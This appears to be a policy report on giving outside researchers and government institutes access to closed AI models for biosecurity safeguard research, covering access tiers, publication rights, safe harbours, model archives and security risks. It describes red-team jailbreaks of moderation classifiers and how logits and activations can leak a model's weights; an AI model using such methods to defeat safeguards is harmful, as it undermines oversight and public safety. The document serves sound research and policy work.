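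OpenAI reported that by the end of the main testing period, AISI thought the full moderation system had become substantially stronger. Finding a universal attack now took sophisticated techniques, and the attempts set off many moderation flags. OpenAI would probably have noticed a malicious user doing the same thing and eventually banned the account.

The company had switched off those bans for AISI, which also knew how the safeguards worked. AISI's successes show that weaknesses existed, but not how hard they would have been for an outsider to find. The number of flags before each successful attack would be a useful measure of this difficulty, and the company could publish it without describing the attack. Neither company reports this number for biology, the hours the institutes spent, or the number of failed attempts. OpenAI does report a success rate of about 50% for an attack that CAISI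 developed in a separate test of ChatGPT Agent's computer security. It fixed that problem within one business day.

Less is public about how the institutes worked on biology in 2026. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* reports that outside groups have continued to evaluate its models before release, and names CAISI and AISI among its biosecurity partners. That is good evidence that the relationships have lasted, but it does not show which model versions or internal materials the institutes now receive.

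### Three levels of access

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues try to make it concrete by distinguishing the depth of access to the model, the information provided with it, and the time allowed.

Their table of access methods starts with no access before release. At this level, an evaluator can test only the commercial product, and its usage limits may prevent enough runs for a reliable estimate. Black-box access before release covers helpful-only versions, checkpoints from training, the model's raw reasoning, and the ability to turn classifiers on and off. Grey-box access adds information such as the classifiers' responses. With white-box access, an evaluator can also inspect the classifiers directly and test them separately from the model.

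Charnock and colleagues combine these methods with information and time to form three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box methods, including helpful-only versions | Unfiltered fine-tuning, token probabilities, classifier responses | Activations, gradients, custom loss functions, full access to classifiers |
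| Information | Topics left out of the training data, system prompt, design and performance of filters | Settings used in deployment, methods of the company's own tests | Contents of the training data, full internal reports, data used to train refusals |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability |

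Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three standards in the code, "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes, and think companies could clearly provide AL2 today. OpenAI and Anthropic had already provided most of AL1's model access in 2025, and Anthropic had also provided classifier scores, which belong to AL2. The companies' accounts do not mention the unfiltered fine-tuning that AL2 also requires. According to Charnock and colleagues, nobody had yet piloted white-box access for outside evaluators on a closed model.

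The levels suit capability tests better than some kinds of safeguard research. Charnock and colleagues' table of methods classes a limited view of activations as grey-box, but AL2 leaves it out, so an evaluator who wanted to train a probe on refusals would have to ask for AL3. Someone studying data filtering would have the same problem, because at AL1 and AL2 the developer says which topics it excluded from training but not how much material on them got past the filter. A developer could share the activations or the filtering data separately, since Charnock and colleagues expect companies to mix levels and want people to use the taxonomy as a menu.

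They read the code as requiring at least AL1, including helpful-only versions. This reading is partly an inference from a passage on monitoring models after release, which calls for versions with the fewest safety mitigations. They acknowledge that others could read the code differently, and that they worked from public reports, which may not reflect what companies provide in private.

The EU's AI Act has more force than the code. As adopted in 2024, it gives the European Commission enforcement powers over general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses access can be fined. But the Commission can use Article 92 only to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, so the article doesn't give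 a university group the right to run its own experiment.

### A week or a month

Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the code considers 20 business days (four working weeks) appropriate for most evaluations. Claude Sonnet 4's evaluators had one week.

They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can use existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but usually cannot design new methods or repeat tests that went wrong. In their tampering research, for example, Hossain and colleagues tried nine attacks with 40 settings each, or 360 trials per model. To match that, an evaluator would have to finish 72 trials a day over five working days or 18 a day over 20 days, and neither schedule would leave time to investigate a surprising result.

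The American arrangement is no more generous. It allows at most 30 calendar days, about the same as the European minimum of 20 business days, which takes up 28 calendar days.

Longer tests can delay a release and take up the developer's staff time. The developer may also keep changing the model during testing, so that the evaluators get results for a version that nobody will use.

OpenAI and AISI avoided some of this by not tying their work to a single launch. They met about once a week from May to August 2025, and AISI tested successive prototypes across two products. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days to test a model before release, but a standing collaboration can go on much longer. Because a company can keep improving classifiers after launch, this arrangement suits research on them better than a test meant to inform one release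 decision would.

### What the institutes publish

AISI can publish detailed results when it chooses to. On 1 December 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a simulated company network in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes AISI's technical report, which gives the median time, token use and cost of a run. AISI also said that it had tested the models with their safeguards disabled, that nobody was defending the network, and that a mistake in its setup had given the models a better starting position than intended.

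These details help outsiders judge a test they cannot repeat. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the test in just over five hours for $50. The median was 15.4 hours and $168, so TRT Haber's figures probably come from one of the fastest runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model and published the results about two weeks after OpenAI released it.

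Testing in biology requires more secrecy, because a full account of a successful jailbreak could help someone get hazardous answers. AISI could still publish how many attempts its staff made, how many succeeded and how the success rate changed after each fix. The two companies' accounts of 2025 contain no such series of figures, so readers cannot tell how much each fix helped.

The American reviews are more closed. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the framework was still confidential in September 2026, and neither the government nor the companies had to release results or name the participants. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process productive, but outsiders cannot check that.

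Publication would not solve every problem with these tests. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, says it is very difficult to ensure that results hold outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, adds that testing a whole system instead of just a model introduces more sources of variation. This especially affects the institutes' work on biological safeguards, because the system they test includes filters, monitors and account bans that the company can change separately.

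### The experiments this route can replace

The institutes could not have done most of their work at OpenAI and Anthropic with public weights, which come without a company's monitors, classifiers and account bans. For this part of safeguard research, privileged access is more than a substitute for an open model, because it lets testers test the protections that real users and attackers encounter.

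Government testing with privileged access replaces much less of the research that people now do on downloaded models. An outside team that wants to build on AISI's biological work does not have its prompts, its attack methods or the versions it tested. Repeating the work becomes even harder once OpenAI fixes a weakness that AISI found, because the product no longer contains the safeguard that AISI tested. Even AISI could then repeat the test only if OpenAI had kept the old prototype. The fix is a success for public safety, but other scientists cannot reproduce AISI's conclusion.

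The institutes' own research suggests the same limit. AISI has some of the best access to closed models anywhere, but it still does part of its work on models that others can download. When its staff worked with O'Brien and colleagues on data filtering, the team trained its own models and published them, which it could hardly have done with a company's models. AISI also uses public models to track the gap between open and closed systems, and found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier.

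### Institutes as hosts for other researchers

An institute could let outside scientists study closed models through its own access. AISI already awards grants and has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. A grant funds a project but does not necessarily give the recipient access to a closed model, so the institute would also have to arrange that access.

RAND's collaboration with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is a possible template outside government. RAND's *Canary* describes plans to develop transparent methods for testing models before release, including research on biosecurity, and to share results with other researchers. One aim is to "lower barriers for responsible research". Shared methods would help groups that already have access to a model, but *Canary* does not mention places for visiting scientists.

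Secondment would be the simplest form of hosting. A university researcher would join the institute for some months, follow its security rules and work with the same model versions as its staff. Secondment would suit research on classifiers, where progress depends on seeing how the system responds and trying again. The researcher would also bring methods new to the institute's staff.

A team studying refusals could send its prompts to the institute without anyone having to relocate. Institute staff would run the prompts on the helpful-only and refusing models, each with the classifiers on and off, and return the graded results. With BioTIER's 542 prompts and ten repetitions, the four versions would produce 542 × 10 × 4 = 21,680 answers, which is a modest job for an automated system. The team would not have to handle a helpful-only model. If the institute ran the same prompts for a second team,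 it could also check whether the first result could be reproduced.

Both arrangements would need the developers' consent, because their agreements are with governments, not with the governments' guests. The agreements would have to say what a guest may publish and how long a company may delay publication while it fixes a weakness. Some guests might not qualify. CAISI's agreements allow for classified testing, ExecutiveGov reports, and most academics lack the necessary clearance. Nationality could also be an obstacle. Bloomberg reports that earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A similar rule would make it very hard for AISI to host researchers studying American models.

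Unlearning research would be the hardest work to host because it depends on repeated fine-tuning. As the companies describe them, the 2025 collaborations did not include this even for the institutes' own staff. To support this work, an institute could start with its own models, like those in the filtering study, and keep them unchanged for years so that different teams could test their methods on the same weights.

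## Independence, replication and the choice of research questions

Few researchers have access to an institute that could keep a model unchanged for them. The company that owns a closed model decides who may use it, what they may publish and how long it stays available. These decisions can change what researchers study, even when the company's interface could support the experiment they wanted to run.

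### Safety research in 2023

In April 2023, Bucknall and Trager collected safety papers that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture had published since 2020, and added relevant papers that cited them. For each of the 66 papers, they recorded how the researchers had obtained the models they studied.

| Who wrote the paper | Their organisation's own model | Hosted interface | Open model | A mixture | Total |
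|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company researchers | 26 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 37 |
| Academics | 1 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 18 |
| Both together | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Independent researchers | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Company researchers mostly studied models their employer had built, while academics relied on open ones. Five of the 15 evaluation papers used only a hosted interface, but none of the 19 alignment papers or 25 interpretability papers did.

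The sample began with companies' own publications, so it probably overstates their share of the field. It also leaves out projects that researchers abandoned, which is where a lack of access would do the most harm. Bucknall and Trager therefore interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all based mainly at universities, said access often decided whether they could do a project. One said their laboratory had "just settled on other projects to avoid the limitations". Another needed to fine-tune a model to see how its behaviour changed, but open weights did not solve the problem because fine-tuning the largest open models was too expensive and complicated.

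Eight interviewees complained that companies disclosed too little about their models. Bucknall and Trager give the example of a researcher who explained a model's behaviour by assuming that its developer had trained it on human feedback. The researcher learned after publication that this assumption was wrong, which invalidated the explanation. Someone studying refusals could likewise attribute them to training the model never had.

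These findings are dated because Bucknall and Trager gathered the papers before Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, and academics have had much better open models since.

### Whether researchers use the largest open models

Newer surveys are larger, but none isolates research on safeguards. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) found 258 papers from 2019 to 2024 (242 without duplicates) that needed an open model's weights. About two-thirds fine-tuned the model and 27% examined its internals. In one paper, researchers identified layers of Llama 2 and Mistral models that were critical to safety and edited them to resist jailbreaks.

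Miller and colleagues compared open-model papers that needed access to weights with 137 papers that used closed models. In nearly all of the closed-model papers, researchers only prompted the model. In eight they fine-tuned it, but Miller's team found those eight only by searching for them specifically. The two samples cannot show how common each kind of research is, because the team selected the open-model papers for needing weights, but they do show how narrow research on closed models had remained.

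Most of the open models in the survey had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, so they could run on one processor or a small cluster. This is relevant to a comment on Greenblatt's post, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, which disputed his claim that open weights help safety research. The commenter replied that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's large R1 and V3 models and had instead used smaller ones, such as an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. If so, developers could withhold the weights of their largest models and still provide most of the research benefit, at least until small models could help with biological weapons. The commenter added that developers lose less by filtering virology out of a small model's training data, because customers who want the best performance choose a large model anyway.

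People who replied pointed out that researchers did use Llama 70B, and that models of this size could come quite close to the frontier. They also predicted that better tools would make larger models easier to study. But the discussion did not rule out a substantial chance that further open releases would hardly matter to safety research.

Use of the families that include very large open models has grown since then. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million scientific articles and found 157,446 that used language models between January 2023 and June 2026. The table gives the shares for the first half of 2026.

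| Model family | Papers using one family | Papers using several families |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| gpt-oss | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Kimi | 0.1% | 4.8% |
| Any open-weight family | 44.0% | 87.2% |

DeepSeek and Kimi models are fairly common in comparisons, but few papers rely on them alone. The figures count model families, so a small distilled DeepSeek model counts the same as the full R1. They also don't separate researchers who downloaded the weights from those who sent prompts to a hosted copy, and they cover all of science.

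Individual safeguard studies suggest that much of the growth comes from prompting. BioTIER and RefusalBench both included Kimi K2.6, but only to count its refusals. The tampering studies by Hossain, Che and their colleagues mostly used models with eight billion parameters or fewer, although the Safety Gap Toolkit included much larger ones. These few studies don't cover the whole field, but they support the commenter's view for experiments that change the weights.

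If that view is right, withholding the largest weights would stop little of the tampering research that outsiders do today. Tampering research on the largest models could still be valuable. A team without the hardware to fine-tune a very large model may not download one even if it wants to study it, and a hosted service might let that team run experiments it cannot run now.

A model's popularity is also a poor measure of how much researchers value openness. Dunivin estimates that researchers at Chinese institutions have 2.23 times the odds of choosing an open-weight model, mainly because they choose Chinese ones. Earlier, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that Llama was popular among people who test safeguards because they could attack it on their own machines without losing an account.

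### Selecting applicants

Some companies run programmes that give researchers free credits or deeper access. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI's staff makes it easier to get into its programme. Applicants without such connections may never get an answer. Seger and colleagues had predicted this. The evidence consists of informal conversations among people who already do this work, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is skewed and that a backlog of applications may be part of the problem.

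Companies have to select which researchers get access. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) warns that outside access can expose trade secrets and the controls that prevent misuse, and concludes that someone must vet researchers. In biosecurity, even strong critics of the companies would hardly want every applicant to receive a helpful-only model. But a company that chooses who tests its product has an interest in the results.

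Longpre and colleagues would let universities, government bodies or civil society groups approve researchers instead. Each partner would receive its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse traced to them. They suggest a trial with the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, through which companies already donate computing credits. The University of Michigan has played a similar role in giving researchers independent access to Meta's social media data.

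A company could still limit independent research by accepting only a few partners or excluding those that criticize it. Because partners are responsible for misuse, a university that would have to answer for a leaked biological weapons protocol may also reject unusual projects that a company with its own security team would have accepted.

Bucknall and Trager also suggest a board, independent of the company's own research, to weigh the risks and benefits of each project. The board could know more about the model than a university does, but its independence would depend on who appointed and paid its members. Either kind of body could publish how many applications it rejected and why, so that outsiders could tell favouritism from a backlog.

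### Permission to publish

The clearest documented restriction on publication comes from Thinking Machines Lab, which requires recipients of its safety grants to get written approval to publish. Such a clause can affect research even if the company never blocks a paper, because researchers may avoid projects whose results the company might dislike.

Bucknall and Trager expect deeper access to bring similar conditions. They recommend that companies tell trusted researchers more about a model's size and training, provided the researchers do not share it. Researchers might then be unable to publish some results. Companies keep such information secret partly for safety. Even a model's size can give competitors a target, and other developers can cheaply copy some of a model's abilities by training on its answers. Companies also want to protect their intellectual property, and the two motives often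 lead to the same restriction.

These reasons can justify leaving a model's design out of a paper, but they are much weaker grounds for withholding a refusal rate, because a competitor could learn almost nothing from it about how to build the model. A general right of approval lets the company block publication of both.

Even without an explicit ban, uncertainty about what they may release can change what researchers share and study. According to Longpre and colleagues, some researchers share findings only with close contacts, which makes the work harder to reproduce, and others choose less offensive or dangerous attacks to study. In biosecurity, this could lead to many papers on how often models mistakenly refuse harmless questions and few on the safeguards against catastrophic harm.

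The remedy is to settle publication rights before the experiment starts. Longpre and colleagues draft two commitments. Researchers would report a flaw promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company would promise not to use possible harm to its own interests as a reason to limit research.

A fixed publication delay works for a flaw in a hosted classifier, because the company can repair it in the meantime. But hazardous biological detail remains dangerous after 90 days, and so does an attack on an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the model. A biosecurity contract could therefore let the company permanently remove specified details but guarantee the researcher's right to publish the failure rate, the number of attempts and the version tested. Someone outside the company would have to settle disputes, because the company could easily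 call a result hazardous when it is only embarrassing.

Open weights come with contracts too. Longpre and colleagues note that the Llama 2 licence ends a user's rights if the model's outputs become part of intellectual property litigation. But researchers do not need Meta's approval to publish, and Meta cannot take back weights they have already downloaded.

### Account bans and safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues know of public-interest researchers who lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They describe only one case, to protect the others' anonymity. Midjourney, an image-generation company, repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen after he investigated what he called its "visual plagiarism problem". He received no warning or explanation, and the lost subscriptions cost hundreds of dollars. Southen is a co-author of the paper, so this is a first-hand account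 from one side of the dispute. The case does not involve biology, but the rules that allowed the suspensions are of the same kind that biosecurity researchers would face.

A company has a strong reason to close accounts used to ask for help with weapons. The request looks the same whether it comes from a researcher or an attacker, and a ban stops an attacker from trying again.

Researchers may also fear a lawsuit. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows a company to sue people who exceed their authorised access to a computer. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits getting around technical protections. NTIA notes that a 2021 Supreme Court decision may have narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act but has not ended researchers' worries.

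Longpre and colleagues propose that AI companies make two promises to researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, a role that Meta and Anthropic had under their policies at the time. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts from suspension and let them appeal if the company suspends one by mistake. After reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its existing legal protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety, although Longpre and colleagues call the new scope somewhat ambiguous.

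Under the legal proposal, researchers' conduct is judged after the fact. This works reasonably well for copyright, where a court can award damages, but poorly for biological weapons, because nobody can retrieve a dangerous answer once a model has given it to the wrong person. Longpre and colleagues also describe review in advance, which would suit biosecurity better. A reviewer could approve named accounts and a fixed set of prompts before the researcher sends any of them.

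Neither promise would turn off the classifiers or supply a helpful-only model, so a safe harbour mainly protects research on the deployed system.

### Models that change or disappear

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* gives an early example of how results can change when a provider updates a model. On a test of whether numbers are prime, the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can rerun the test on them.

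The same problem affects safeguard research. Suppose one team had published GPT-5.5's first refusal rate on BioTIER, 67%, and another had tried to replicate it in July, when the rate was 52%. With 398 prompts, the standard error of each figure is at most 2.5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The first team might have made a mistake, the second might have scored the answers differently, or OpenAI might have changed the system.

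If the original system were still available, the second team could run its own code on it. A result near 67% would support the first team's finding and suggest that the system had changed. A result near 52% would suggest that the two teams' methods differed. Without the original, the second team cannot check the old result, although it can still describe the new system.

A single successful jailbreak proves that a safeguard could fail, and the proof stands after the company fixes the flaw, provided that the team kept good records. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* accepts closed models for such "existence proofs". But measuring refusal rates, comparing models and showing that a safeguard is hard to undo all require a system that stays the same.

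Developers cannot simply leave every old version in public use, because each one takes up processors that could be used for paying customers, and an old classifier may have a weakness that attackers know about. Bucknall and Trager recommend keeping older models in a research interface, which could be separate from the commercial service. The public would get the repaired classifier, while approved researchers could still test the old one.

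### What an archive would have to promise

The 2026 paper on scientific inference asks three things of a provider: a way to choose the exact version, continued access to old versions for a reasonable period, and some assurance that users can trust both. It knew of no provider that offered them. An archive for safeguard research would have to go further and promise to:

- preserve the whole system, including the classifiers and their thresholds, the system prompt, the sampling settings, and the software and numerical precision used to run the model;
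- keep the helpful-only twin and any fine-tuned or unlearned versions on which a published result depends;
- state how long all this will remain available, counted from publication, since peer review can outlast a commercial model;
- admit other qualified teams on the same terms as the first, including teams that expect to refute it.

Researchers would also need evidence that the archived model is the original. The developer could publish a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the file of weights that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. Remote users cannot calculate the hash without the file, so an independent auditor would have to check it. Researchers could more easily send the model a fixed set of prompts and compare the token probabilities with those from the first study. However, this could miss a small change, and an identical model can produce slightly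 different probabilities on different hardware.

Running old models would cost more than storing them. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive, but running it requires many expensive processors. An archive could therefore store old models and load each one for a few weeks when enough researchers had asked for it, which would make replication slow but possible.

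A company's promise can lapse if the company closes or changes its policies. An outside body could hold a copy of the weights in case this happened, although that would create another place from which someone could steal them.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can keep a private archive without such promises. Researchers should still record where and when they got the file and how they ran it, because hosts may remove or update the public copy. A replication may also need more than the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* favours open release because it lets outsiders check developers' safety claims, but it concedes that nobody can reproduce the training from the weights alone. A team repeating a study of data filtering also needs the training data and code, whether the model is open or closed.

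## Security of deeper access and the risk that remains

An outside archive gives thieves another place to look for a model's weights, and any deeper access gives outsiders something they did not have before. According to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, a developer that does not publish a model can still update, restrict or withdraw it, and can see who is using it for what. In September 2026, Anthropic revealed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News reported that the company could detect this partly because Claude runs on a system it oversees. Anthropic banned the accounts and reported them.

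Research access could erode these benefits in three ways. Someone could leak the model or its design, an insider could misuse a helpful-only or retrained version, or hazardous findings from the research could spread. Each risk needs its own precautions, because a limit that stops people from copying a model may not stop an insider from getting a single dangerous answer.

### What outputs and internals reveal

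An adversary can copy or approximate a model without obtaining its weights file. Hurel and colleagues distinguish model theft, in which an adversary gets a working copy, from capability reconstruction, in which the adversary learns enough about the training to build a similar model. Theft includes distillation, which is training a new model on the original's answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models through the ordinary commercial interface.

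Token probabilities reveal more about a model than its text does. A language model's last step multiplies a list of activations by a fixed table of weights to get a score for every token. If the list has 16,384 numbers and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, the scores can vary in only 16,384 independent ways. Anyone who collects enough complete sets of scores can therefore work out the length of the list, which is the model's width. Hurel and colleagues cite research in which Nicholas Carlini and others recovered part of a commercial model.

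Activations can reveal the weights themselves. Many steps inside a model are linear, so that

y = Wx

where x is the list of numbers entering the step, y is the list leaving it and W is the grid of weights. With enough independent pairs of x and y, simple algebra gives W. Rounding makes this less exact in practice, but a service that returned raw values from both sides of every linear step would come close to giving the model away.

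A provider can reduce these leaks by making outputs coarser, for example by rounding the probabilities or returning only the highest few, but a researcher might then miss a small change in how close the model came to answering. Tlaie and Farrell also discuss adding random noise to results, which would hide small effects too. Query limits slow distillation, which usually requires a great many answers.

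The strongest protection is to run the analysis on the provider's machines and return only the result. Tlaie and Farrell suggest limiting bandwidth as well, to make large thefts slow and easy to notice. At one gigabyte a day, copying the largest Llama 3.1 model's 810 GB of weights would take more than two years. A researcher who wanted only the accuracy of some probes would hardly be affected by the limit, but one who wanted every activation for 1,000 prompts would also wait more than two years.

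Deeper access can still reveal small details of a model's design. A trained probe has one weight for each activation, so even returning the probe reveals the width of the layer. The developer has to decide which details are worth protecting, because hiding all of them would rule out most interpretability research.

### An insider with a helpful-only model

Hurel and colleagues rate how much each type of access contributes to each risk. Their ratings, which they call indicative, draw on three workshops in late 2025 and consultations with individual experts, involving 39 people in all. The table shows some of these ratings. "Weaponisation" means using a model's abilities to cause real harm.

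| Type of access | Model theft | Bypassing safeguards | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Evaluation data and results | Not applicable | Medium | Low | High |

Across the categories, they consider changing a model's internals the riskiest type of access, and rank queries and evaluation results among the least risky. This ranking can mislead in biosecurity, because a helpful-only model is dangerous even when users can only send it ordinary queries.

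Query limits offer little protection because a refusal experiment may need 20,000 answers, while a malicious insider might need only a few and could hide those requests among the rest. A host could instead review the prompts beforehand, run them itself and return grades without the answers. The researcher would then have to trust the grading, or ask a cleared member of the host's staff to check a sample.

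Hurel and colleagues worry that someone with permission to change a model could plant a hidden weakness that affects everyone who later uses it. Keeping the researcher's retrained copy separate from the commercial service removes most of that danger. The host also has to control who can query that copy and delete it when the project ends.

Insiders can also do damage by accident. Tlaie and Farrell rank threats by the attacker's resources and by how much intent each requires. Their examples include an evaluator who stores login details insecurely and a disgruntled contractor who leaks information. Vetting might screen out the contractor, but it would do little to prevent the evaluator's mistake.

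### Findings that stay dangerous

Even when the model is secure, safeguard research can produce hazardous results, such as a prompt that defeats a classifier or a correct answer to a dangerous question. Hurel and colleagues describe how a contractor for Anthropic left guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning in a folder that anyone could open. No evidence emerged that anyone had misused it, but exposing a folder of successful biological jailbreaks would have been much worse.

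*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) describes a small international organisation that tested whether AI-altered genetic sequences could get past DNA order screening and now holds data on which tests succeeded. Sharing the data would help others improve screening but could also help someone evade it. The organisation is considering several tiers of access, based on whether it has verified an applicant's identity and links to the life sciences and whether the applicant has a reasonable explanation for the request. Applicants would also sign a data agreement. The main obstacles are staff time and legal fees. Most scientific journals also expect open data, and several interviewees had negotiated with publishers over what to withhold.

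Keeping weights private does little to reduce this risk. A team that attacks a downloaded model can produce the same kind of hazardous transcript, and no provider will have a log of it. A hosted service might be safer, because the transcripts could stay on its machines. Hurel and colleagues suggest contracts that require evaluators to report a dangerous capability to the developer within a set number of hours, along with legal protection for good-faith research.

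### Safeguards and their costs

The table lists the main precautions proposed by Hurel and colleagues and by Tlaie and Farrell. The last column combines the drawbacks they mention with others that follow from the needs of safeguard research.

| Precaution | What it helps prevent | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting people and institutions | Deliberate misuse by insiders | Takes time and can favour well-known institutions |
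| Isolated environment with no export | Copying weights or hazardous answers | Rules out bulk downloads and slows exploratory work |
| Room on the developer's premises | Theft over the internet | Travel, scheduling and visits across borders |
| Secure enclave | Spying by whoever runs the machine | Unproven for very large models as of 2025 |
| Complete logs | Misuse that would otherwise go unnoticed | Somebody must review them, and they reveal the researcher's methods |
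| Accounts that expire | Use of old or stolen login details | Can cut off a project before anyone has replicated it |

Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site work because the developer keeps full control of the weights. They consider it currently unfeasible, mainly because no global authority oversees AI as the International Atomic Energy Agency oversees nuclear energy, and because governments may fear that foreign inspectors are spies. These are serious obstacles to compulsory inspections but much weaker ones to voluntary visits, which Tlaie and Farrell support. A university team could visit a company in its own country without waiting for a treaty. The greater problem for such a team is that tampering research can take thousands of training runs, which would require a long stay on site.

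A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a sealed area of a computer where code can run without the machine's operator seeing the data. Researchers could use one to run experiments on private weights. Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising way to keep the inputs to a remote evaluation private, but wrote in 2025 that nobody knew whether they could handle models with billions of parameters. A year later, Hurel and colleagues recommended enclaves, among other controls, without estimating their cost or readiness.

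Other cryptographic tools are further from use. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, but Tlaie and Farrell say it is far from ready for modern language models. Zero-knowledge proofs would let a developer prove a claim about a model without revealing the model, but nobody has shown that they work on models as large as the leading ones.

A service that opened now would therefore depend mostly on ordinary security: screened staff, hardware login keys, isolated machines, logs and prompt removal of old accounts. Hurel and colleagues find that stolen credentials and lingering access make the other threats worse at every level, so these measures matter even for researchers who only send prompts. These measures would not reliably stop a well-resourced state. Tlaie and Farrell put state espionage at the top of their scale, but developers already face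 that threat before they admit any researchers.

### A few institutions with a copy

A developer could give copies of the weights to a few vetted institutions, an option between publishing them and offering only an interface. A national laboratory, for example, could keep the weights on machines that block exports and let approved researchers work there. The researchers could train the model with a new unlearning loss or alter any layer without waiting for the developer to build a service. The institution could also keep a version that the developer had withdrawn from sale.

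In February 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and someone then published the full model, including its weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues blame the leak on human and technical errors and inadequate protection, since Meta had not restricted access to the underlying files. Keeping a model on machines that block exports would be safer than sending files to individual researchers, but less convenient, because researchers could not take the model back to their own laboratories.

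Each extra copy of the weights still gives attackers another target. If, for illustration, each institution has a 1% chance of losing the weights in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of ten institutions loses them that year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. This is a strong reason to choose two or three custodians and have them provide access to everyone else.

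National laboratories are plausible hosts. The US laboratories that Carter and Butchello interviewed were confident they had the computers, legal staff and vetting procedures to host even very large biological models. This self-assessment does not establish that they could protect a frontier language model from a foreign intelligence service. A laboratory run by one government may also struggle to win the trust of researchers from other countries.

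Custody therefore makes most sense for unlearning and tampering research, which needs so much control over the model that a remote service would be hard to build. It would be an unnecessary risk for refusal research, which needs only prompts and answers.

### Matching access to the tool and the user

Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. It concerns biological AI tools, which learn from biological data and help with tasks such as protein design. The framework combines the risk of the tool with the form in which people receive it:

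| Risk of misuse | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through a hosted interface |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2. Low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3. Medium | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4. High | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

Hosting a tool relaxes the user requirements by one level, because the host can monitor use and keep the built-in protections in place. Carter and Butchello would assign level 1 to a model that predicts whether proteins interact, and level 4 to a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and checked against new laboratory data on how variants behave. They expect fewer tools at the two higher levels.

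The checks on users become stricter in the same way. An institutional email address might be enough to show affiliation at the lowest level of checking. The next level adds stronger proof of identity and evidence that the person belongs to the scientific community, such as publications or conference participation. For the full version of a level 4 tool, the host would also check the project, such as by reviewing its funding documents or contacting a colleague who knows about it.

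This scheme would need some changes for safeguard research. A helpful-only language model is not a biological AI tool in Carter and Butchello's sense, and its risk depends on which safeguards are missing as well as the knowledge it contains. But their tests of legitimacy could suit computer scientists better than a biosafety certificate would, because a record of published AI safety research could count. They also want hosts to accept peer review and reproducibility as legitimate reasons for access whenever possible. A team hoping to refute an earlier result would then have grounds to request access.

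Some abilities may be too dangerous for any tier of ordinary users. *ABC-Bench* tests three abilities and recommends that developers offer tiered access to two of them and suppress the third, evading DNA screening, for everyone. Safeguard researchers would need a narrow exception to check whether the suppression works.

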